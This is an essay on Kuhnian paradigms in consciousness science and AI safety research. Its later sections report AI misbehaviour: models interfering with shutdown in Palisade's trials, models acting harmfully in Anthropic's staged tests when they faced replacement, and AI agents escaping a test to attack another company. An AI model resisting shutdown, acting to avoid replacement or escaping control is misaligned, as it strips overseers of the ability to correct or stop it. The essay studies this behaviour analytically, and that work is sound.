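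Hull, Tessner and Diamond also recorded what scientists believed, not how they used their influence. Their figures therefore do not distinguish an elderly professor who rejected evolution but did nothing about it from one who refused to hire anyone who accepted it.

### When a leading scientist dies early

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that this study and two later ones gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept new paradigms. They suspected that powerful scientists have more effect on normal science, where nobody has a discovery too important for others to ignore, so they examined what happens to a biomedical field when one of its leading scientists dies.

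Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used a computer program to find papers on closely related topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. They treated each group of related papers as a small subfield. They then matched the 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist with 31,142 subfields whose elite scientists were still alive, were of similar age and had written similarly cited papers.

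They then compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups after the death. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the general growth of science. (They left out papers by the stars themselves, whose output obviously stopped.)

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
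| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, later among the most cited 1% | +38% |
| By everyone else, later among the least cited 25% | −3% (not clearly different from zero) |

The 8.6 per cent figure has a margin of error from about 2.5 to 15 per cent. Most of the extra papers came from established researchers in other fields, rather than from beginners or the star's old competitors. They worked on the subfield's usual questions but cited different earlier work. Kuhn had written that the people who invent new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to the field. These researchers were new to the field, but Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that their papers made the older approaches obsolete.

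The stars seem to have had little direct control over who entered their fields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant panels, and only three edited journals. Outsiders' papers increased by about 13 per cent after the deaths of stars in the more cited half. The increase was about 4 per cent for the less cited half, which could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, even when that scientist did not try to stop them.

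The star's former co-authors may have had more control. Outsiders' papers increased less in subfields where these co-authors had sat on grant panels or received a large share of the subfield's funding. But these comparisons are imprecise, and the correlations may reflect other differences between subfields.

The study therefore has some evidence about control of a field but none about whether the stars stubbornly rejected new ideas, which nobody measured. An open-minded scientist who solved the best problems first would also have discouraged outsiders. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what leading scientists thought of a new approach and how they voted on grants and appointments. The results may also not apply to mathematics, where research groups are very small, or to particle physics, where they are enormous.

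In 2022, Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and James Evans analysed about 240 million articles and reported that, as scientists get older, their papers become less likely to change the direction of research and more likely to criticise new work. This is better evidence of conservatism because it concerns what the older scientists themselves wrote. It does not show that they were wrong, since most new ideas deserve some criticism.

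### Rivals who design a test together

Researchers can study current disputes as well as past ones, by asking the rivals what evidence would count against their views. In an adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival views design a study together and state in advance what each view predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named and promoted the method, and people who disagree about the risks of AI have since tried it.

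The method worked well in an example from 1988. Gary Latham had found that people perform equally well whether they help to set a goal or someone assigns it to them. Miriam Erez had found that they do better if they help to set it. They ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, as mediator, and traced most of the difference to their instructions. Latham had explained to people why they should accept an assigned goal, while Erez had simply told them what it was. The three published the result together.

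Latham and Erez already agreed on what a goal is and how to measure performance. Supporters of different theories of consciousness disagree much more, even about where an explanation should start.

Global neuronal workspace theory, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, starts from what the brain does with information. It holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network of brain areas suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the process.

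Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin and others developed integrated information theory by starting from features of experience, such as its unity and its detail, and asking what sort of physical system could have them. According to the theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Tononi and his colleagues think the network with the most phi is probably at the back of the brain.

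In 2018 a group that became the Cogitate Consortium began planning an experiment on the two theories. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Its authors included Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, another supporter of integrated information theory. Nobody could directly test the mathematical idea behind either theory, so the proponents agreed on predictions about where and when the brain would be active. They also agreed in advance which results would count as failures.

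### What the experiment found

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the consortium's results. The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw either of two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, the letters and shapes had nothing to do with the task, so brain activity in response to them was less likely to come from deciding whether to press the button.

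The researchers measured blood flow in 120 participants and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Scientists who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the first two groups, they used a third of the data to settle on their methods and the rest for the test.

| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
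|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas show what a person is seeing | The back of the brain, with nothing added by the front | The front as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| Activity while the picture is visible | Continues at the back throughout | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some places at the back stayed active throughout; the front had the first burst but not the second |
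| Coordination between areas | Lasting, within the back | Brief, between back and front | The agreed measure supported neither |

The first row of the table depends on decoding, in which a computer is trained to identify what a person is looking at from their brain activity. With the electrodes, it distinguished faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using activity from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent using the front, where chance was 50. Using both areas was no better than using the back alone. This result agrees with integrated information theory, but its proponents had said beforehand that they did not consider the prediction critical, and many other theories predict the same.

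The workspace theory did worst on its prediction that the front of the brain would show one burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern. Weak signals are an unlikely explanation, because 99 of these electrodes responded when pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere responded when pictures vanished. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. That was enough for integrated information theory to pass, although activity there gave no lasting information about which way a face was turned.

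Integrated information theory did worst on coordination between brain areas. Its proponents had predicted that the areas for recognising faces and objects would stay in step with the areas that first process vision, for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found only brief coordination, and at slower rhythms than predicted. The workspace theory also failed on the agreed measure, but the researchers did find the brief link it predicted between the back and front of the brain when they used a different measure, which they had not planned to rely on.

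### How each side explained its failures

Tononi and his colleagues accepted that their prediction about coordination had failed and offered several explanations. Only 12 electrodes were in the areas that first process vision, compared with 472 at the front. Coordination might occur at slower rhythms than they had assumed, and small eye movements might have shifted the picture to different cells after half a second. They also objected that the researchers had departed from the plan by including electrodes that were not active throughout. They still thought the results as a whole supported their theory, because the front of the brain had added nothing.

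The shortage of electrodes is a reasonable excuse, since doctors place them where patients need them and nobody could have set the number in advance. The suggestion about slower rhythms is weaker until someone tests it, because it adjusts the theory to fit a known result.

Supporters of the workspace theory can say that the participants had no reason to attend to when a picture vanished, so the blank screen may never have entered the workspace. Ferrante and colleagues think this leaves something unexplained, because people's experience clearly changes when a face is replaced by a blank screen, and on the workspace theory the front of the brain should have registered that change in some way. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that the theory's proponents have published their own interpretation of the data, and concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed.

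The consortium left readers to weigh the results rather than declaring a winner. It followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successful ones. Although Ferrante and colleagues had given some predictions more weight than others, they admitted that they had no formula for combining different predictions and kinds of measurement into an overall result, and wrote that the field urgently needs one.

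### Whether integrated information theory is science

The dispute became public before the paper was published. According to The New York Times (2025), the consortium presented its results in June 2023, and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in July. He complained that the consortium had not said precisely enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. That September he and others published an open letter, with 124 signatures, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They pointed out that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. The two sides were still arguing in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, when Tononi and his colleagues wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

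Lau and his colleagues were right that the experiment tested claims about the brain and not the claim that consciousness is integrated information. But it also left the core of the workspace theory untested. The idea that plants are slightly conscious is strange, but Brahe found the size of Copernicus's universe strange too. The charge of pseudoscience also fits badly with what the proponents of integrated information theory did. They agreed to a prediction, accepted that it had failed, and named an experiment that could test their explanation for the failure. The astrologers Kuhn described had no such way to test why a horoscope had failed.

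That experiment may come from a sister project in animals, in which researchers can choose where to put the electrodes. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Tononi and Koch are again co-authors, as is Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, compare integrated information theory with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Supporters of all three theories wrote this review together, as part of another joint project to test them. Neither publication reports results. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) makes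 some of the original recordings available, so that anyone can check the consortium's analysis of them.

### What a failed prediction costs

Dehaene and Tononi disagree about what consciousness is, but they agreed on what to measure and which results would count as failures. Afterwards, the main disagreement was about how much the failures mattered. Lau told The New York Times that he had no impression that the results had affected either theory. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. The magazine Nautilus reported that Kahneman, who advised the project, held a similar view.

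Part of the reason is that each theory's supporters can keep its core while changing their assumptions about the brain. As with Brahe and the missing parallax, how much a failure counts depends on how sure someone was of those assumptions. Suppose someone thinks that, if the core of integrated information theory is true, there is a probability h that the brain works as the experimenters assumed and that their electrodes would detect the predicted activity. If the core and these assumptions are all true, the prediction is certain to succeed. If the core is true but the assumptions are not, suppose the prediction is just as likely to succeed as it would be if the core were false. By Bayes's rule, a failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the core by 1 − h.

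If h is 0.9, a person who started at even odds ends with a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.09. If h is 0.3, the same person ends with 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.41.

Before the experiment, the leaders of both theories agreed that its combination of methods was the most powerful and conclusive available, which suggests a fairly high h. Afterwards, Tononi cited too few electrodes and the wrong rhythms, which suggests a lower one. He may have been right to lower it when he learned how few electrodes there were in the areas that first process vision. The plan recorded which predictions mattered most to each theory, but not how much confidence its supporters would lose if one failed. If proponents wrote down a figure for h before seeing the data, they could still revise it, but they would have to explain why.

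## Whether AI safety research has a paradigm

Researchers in AI safety, who try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", after Kuhn's stage in which rival schools have not yet accepted a common model of good work. They say they have no established science to work with, whereas supporters of the two theories of consciousness had neuroscience.

People who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic usually mean alignment, the part that tries to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match what people want. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the research group Dovetail, explains that alignment researchers have no generally accepted concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on a cluster of problems. *There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, defends the claim and adds that researchers cannot yet observe the technology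 they are trying to make safe. That last point is less true than it was, because researchers can now experiment on systems that plan and carry out long tasks. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spoke to 17 safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them than the interviewer had expected opposed such standard views.

Kuhn's history suggests that a field agrees on its terms after one group solves an important problem, although some people conclude that AI safety should agree on its terms first. Electricians accepted Franklin's theory because he explained the Leyden jar, which other schools also thought important. The question for AI safety is therefore whether any group has solved a problem that its rivals care about, in a way those rivals can copy.

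### Exemplars, puzzles and solutions

The best candidate for a shared exemplar is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained one program to predict the answers, and then trained the robot to move in ways the program predicted people would choose. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down a definition of one. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, and companies later used the same feedback method to make them follow instructions.

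The backflip experiment solved a recognised problem and left many puzzles open, as Kuhn required of a paradigm. But safety researchers do not agree that its method, training a system to produce what people approve of, solves alignment. When people cannot check the work, the system may learn to produce answers that only look right. Some researchers treat this as a puzzle to solve by improving the method, while others think it shows that alignment requires a different approach.

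Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a trained model, have come closest to normal science. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its researchers had asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that stood for Texas. When they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Other researchers can copy this method, but by Anthropic's account it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the company tried.

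Interpretability researchers disagree about what their explanations are for. Many use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can try to name. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these did worse than a much simpler method at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and gave them a lower priority. Researchers who still use them can accept that result because they want to discover patterns that nobody thought to look for, and the simpler method finds only what it is trained to find.

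Other researchers run evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do. They often reuse one another's tests, so they share puzzles. But they disagree about how much a test on today's models shows about more capable ones, and about how soon those will arrive, as the rival forecasts *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate. One researcher may think a safety method that works now will probably keep working, while another may think it would work now whether or not it will fail later. Like two Bayesians with different likelihoods, they can watch the same method succeed many times without coming closer to agreement.

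The theory of agents, or agent foundations, fits Kuhn's criteria least well. It studies mathematically what it means for something to have goals and act on them, and Dovetail describes many of its problems in this field as searches for definitions. Alex and Elizabeth, in *Empirical vs Mathematical Joints of Nature*, point out that the subject is more like mathematics than science, so it is unclear what a paradigm for it would be. Mathematicians can share methods they agree solve problems. But a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions, and these researchers also need to know whether the definitions fit the AI systems people build.

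AI safety as a whole is pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense, mainly because its researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a solution. Several parts of the field do have exemplars and puzzles.

### Whether the field should want a paradigm

Kuhn based his account mostly on physics, astronomy and chemistry. He said that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, don't have to choose problems because they are urgent, and can wait until they have the tools to solve them. AI safety researchers cannot wait, because companies are already selling AI systems. *There is no royal road to alignment* argues that building powerful AI is engineering but making it safe is science, because safety needs theory first. This division is too neat, since engineers also rely on theories of how bridges fail. An engineering field can manage with several theories at once if its members share standards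 for when a product is safe enough, which aviation has but AI safety lacks.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 against settling on a single paradigm. Researchers could all study one basic idea, such as agency, and hope that understanding it makes alignment easy. But he thought that a science's first paradigm rarely suits its deepest questions, and that better ones take decades or centuries to arrive. Researchers could instead define the problem now by assuming what kind of AI people will build and what it means for that AI to behave well. They would then have clear puzzles, but might solve the wrong problem. Shimi preferred to let several paradigms coexist, with some people studying the assumptions and others working out solutions under each set.

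Readers replied that hardly anyone was calling for a single paradigm. Shimi answered that people had done so in conversation. Another reader thought Shimi's scheme was itself an attempt to give the field a paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed. His warning about early assumptions is still a good one. Much early theory was about an AI that explicitly maximises some quantity, and few people expected the leading systems to be programs trained to continue text.

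Kuhn's case for commitment also applies to AI safety research. Researchers could find the limits of sparse autoencoders because many of them had spent years working out what sparse autoencoders should be able to do. But DeepMind's team exposed the weakness by comparing them with a rival method, as Feyerabend would have advised.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, make a related case for preserving disagreement. For example, if developers ask several people whether a comment is hateful and keep only the majority's answer, they may discard the judgement of those who know most about the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher think disagreement can improve knowledge even on factual questions, but only if it is relevant to the task. Their argument is about developing a single AI system, so it only indirectly supports funding rival research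 programmes.

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests judging an approach to alignment by whether it seems likely to lead to better ones, but notes that people may not be able to tell. Kuhn's value of fruitfulness has the same weakness. The field can still divide its effort between rival approaches, as Musgrave advised.

### The split between safety and ethics

Some safety researchers think Kuhn's account does not fit their field because they agree about ends and are unsure only about means. Whether they agree about ends depends on who counts as a safety researcher. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, which safety researchers often treat as marginal or as a different subject. People who use the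 definition and researchers who exclude this work therefore classify the same papers differently, much as Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers disagreed about which bodies were planets.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. After using a language model to check the matches, they kept 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same group.

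If these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to side, only about half of the collaborations would have been within one side, so the split is real. But it may be less sharp than 83.1 per cent suggests, because about half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists, and the calculation may have left them out or assigned each of them to a side. The published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if it did either.

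Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the split. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. The study leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

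These figures show that the two groups seldom write together, but this doesn't mean they cannot understand each other. Both study why AI systems are hard to inspect, although one calls this interpretability and the other transparency. They disagree mainly about which problems matter. Some ethics researchers think talk of human extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Engineers complain that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Even the word "alignment" can mean keeping a system under control or asking whose values it should follow.

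Many AI experts are also unfamiliar with the vocabulary of alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 of them, mostly academics. Only 47 per cent knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will share some intermediate aims, such as not being switched off. Kuhn expected specialties to develop their own vocabularies, but an expert can learn this idea from one sentence, so the gap is due to ignorance rather than incommensurability.

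### A sixth value and a pilot study

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research needs stricter standards than the rest of AI research. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and they report how well it does on average. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in rare cases or when someone is trying to make it. If it passes 999 of 1,000 tests, they most need to know about the one it failed.

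Navaie therefore adds a sixth value to Kuhn's five, the safety margin in the worst case, and proposes eight principles for research, including independent checks and deliberate attempts to break a result. These additions make it easier to see whether researchers have looked for rare failures, but they do not specify how to weigh the values. Researchers who accept all six could still disagree about whether a method that blocks 99 per cent of harmful answers, but fails on the rest for unknown reasons, is better than one that blocks 95 per cent and whose failures are well understood.

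To see how safety researchers work now, Navaie examined ten papers in a pilot study:

| What the paper included | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Tests of worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Adequate disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

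The four papers with worst-case tests were all about attacks or robustness. None of the six on human feedback or interpretability had such tests, which suggests that standards differ between parts of the field.

Navaie scored the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two readers, is under way. The result on verification also has a simpler explanation, because a paper counted only if it cited an outside check, and it could not cite one that came after publication. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero throughout a separate audit of eight papers, but the published averages, on a scale from 0 to 2, are 0 for attack studies and between 0.75 and 1 for the other groups. The pilot justifies the larger study but is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

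### Scheming or following the prompt

Safety researchers use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn against repeating these mistakes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, at first believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was making sentences, but later saw on videotape that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

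Some safety researchers reply that they often need only a counterexample. If a company claims that its model always follows certain rules, one well-documented failure refutes the claim, even without a control group. This is correct, but a counterexample doesn't show why the model failed, and calling the failure scheming is a claim about why. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* draws the opposite lesson from research on animals. Twentieth-century behaviourists were so wary of treating animals like people that they overlooked complex thought in apes, crows and octopuses. Since researchers have both overestimated and underestimated animal minds, the comparison cannot show which mistake they are making with AI.

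Experiments can do more to test rival explanations of what a model does. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave language models simple tasks and told them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the written reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication, which did not try other ways of shutting a model down.

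Palisade's researchers later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly the models were told to allow shutdown. This agrees with DeepMind's explanation. But the models were unexpectedly less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions to a model.

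Both sides can accept these results, but they disagree about whether to say that a model "resisted shutdown" or "tried to finish its task". DeepMind's experiment counts against the explanation that the model valued its own survival above its instructions. The model may still have a weaker drive to survive, which clear instructions can override.

Researchers who worry about instrumental convergence could reply that a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, even if it doesn't care about survival. On this view, DeepMind's explanation is an example of what they feared. Changing the instructions cannot decide between the two views, because both imply that the interference should stop once the instructions put shutdown first.

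They differ more about goals that a model acquires in training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that some models behaved harmfully in staged tests when they faced replacement, even when their assigned task did not conflict with being replaced. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The scenarios were artificial, so the models may have been responding to cues in the story. A cleaner experiment would be to train a model to pursue some harmless goal, give it no task that conflicts with shutdown, and see whether it still interferes with being shut down.

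## Two rival pictures of AI's future and the evidence between them

Researchers can test how a model reacts to a shutdown by running the model, but they cannot test a ten-year forecast in advance. People who disagree about AI's future therefore have to argue from what has happened so far. The best-known disagreement is between two works published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented a scenario with specific dates in which AI changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, within a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its largest effects to take decades.

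### Where each side puts the bottleneck

In *AI 2027*, change speeds up because AI learns to do AI research. Each generation helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, until AI is far more capable than any person. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, defended it in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the important early users of AI are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces, so it matters little if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt it. A company with superintelligence could use it to get past other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

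Narayanan and Kapoor describe a longer chain, in which researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations gradually change the way they work. Different things limit the speed of each step. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around production lines. A chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, faster research inside an AI company does not by itself bring faster change outside it.

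The two sides also disagree about how people might lose control of AI. Both expect AI to become steadily more capable. *AI 2027* doubts that people can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so it calls for making sure that those systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold that power through ordinary measures such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

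The AI Futures Project responds to the example of self-driving cars by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The cars may have needed two decades only because current programs need so much data, and future programs might need less. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws and the time it takes to run experiments on people. The disagreement is factual, but nobody yet has the kind of AI that would settle it.

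### Worldviews as bundles

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that each side has a worldview made up of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, ways of reasoning, predictions and perhaps values. These parts support one another and form "a tight bundle". They conclude that someone who mixes the two worldviews may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

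The AI Futures Project calls its main disagreement with them "paradigmatic", but then describes a forecast that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and make the supposed limits irrelevant. Events can refute a forecast with a date, so the word has a weaker meaning here than it had for Kuhn.

The idea of a tight bundle is closer to Kuhn's view. But the same guide says a reader can consistently accept its argument about the economy and reject its argument about safety, because the two hardly overlap. If so, people can examine the worldview one piece at a time, as Laudan thought scientists do.

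### Words, evidence and standards

Some of the disagreement is over what "human ability" means. Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of it. The AI Futures Project argued that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never been talking about biology. On their definition, progress in AI can raise human ability too, so an AI that beats every unaided person might still not exceed human ability. But both sides can describe particular contests, such as AI against a team of forecasters with simple software, and agree on who won.

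"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) causes similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a property of a system together with its environment, and think no company could create it in a laboratory just by making models larger. Their opponents treat it as a property of the system alone. The two sides later agreed on a working definition of "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, cooperate and act on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed.

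The sides also disagree about what present evidence shows. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, the American test for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and much of a lawyer's work has no single right answer. They think most AI benchmarks have little construct validity, meaning they do a poor job of measuring what they are supposed to measure. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and useful work but treats it as smaller. It gives particular weight to tests of the skills used in AI research.

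The two sides cite different figures on how doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. About 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different surveys and count different uses. A survey of how often doctors use AI, and for what, would give both sides common evidence.

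Finally, the two sides have different standards for a good account of the future. *AI 2027* argues that forecasts are usually too vague, so it gives a detailed one and offers prizes for the best rival scenarios. When asked what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. They also distrust probabilities of an AI catastrophe, since forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same weakness. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.

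It is fair to ask people who expect slow change for some predictions that could fail within a few years, but not for a full scenario, because they can have good reasons for their view without knowing what course the change will take. Narayanan and Kapoor offered two such predictions, about forecasting and persuasion. Their expectation that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years is much less useful as a test.

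### Looking for a common test

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The participants spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

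The worried group ended at odds of 1 to 4 for a catastrophe, and the sceptics at about 1 to 830. By Bayes's rule, a typical sceptic would need to see evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not before reaching the worried group's estimate.

The participants then looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how each possible answer would change their minds. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI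 would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years.

The deadline for METR's question is still three years away. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, which is part of what the question covers. But an attack alone does not show that an AI could copy itself and keep running while people tried to stop it.

The two sides of the *AI 2027* dispute met in July 2025 for a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two teams revised and published that November.

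*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, lists expectations that both sides shared. Both expected AI to match experts soon on most existing benchmarks, but thought that at the end of 2029 it might still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Until it did, they expected AI to be mostly a tool and to speed up research, but not dramatically. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should not let current AI control critical systems.

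The workshop's failure looks more like underdetermination than incommensurability. The participants understood each other well enough to write the statement, but their pictures implied nearly the same events for the next few years, so it was hard to find a test, at least until events moved faster than either side had expected.

### How the predictions did in 2026

Results so far support the joint statement's prediction that AI might match the best people on tests like ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score was about 0.5 per cent when it released the test in March 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI, but the foundation treats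 the lower figure as the fair comparison.

Both sides predicted this, so it does not favour either. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks have also gained new support. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. These faults, though, made the models look worse than they were.

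Two developments count against the expectation that AI would remain mostly a tool and speed up research only moderately. The first is METR's study of the AI company Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Scores on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that people were still in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant.

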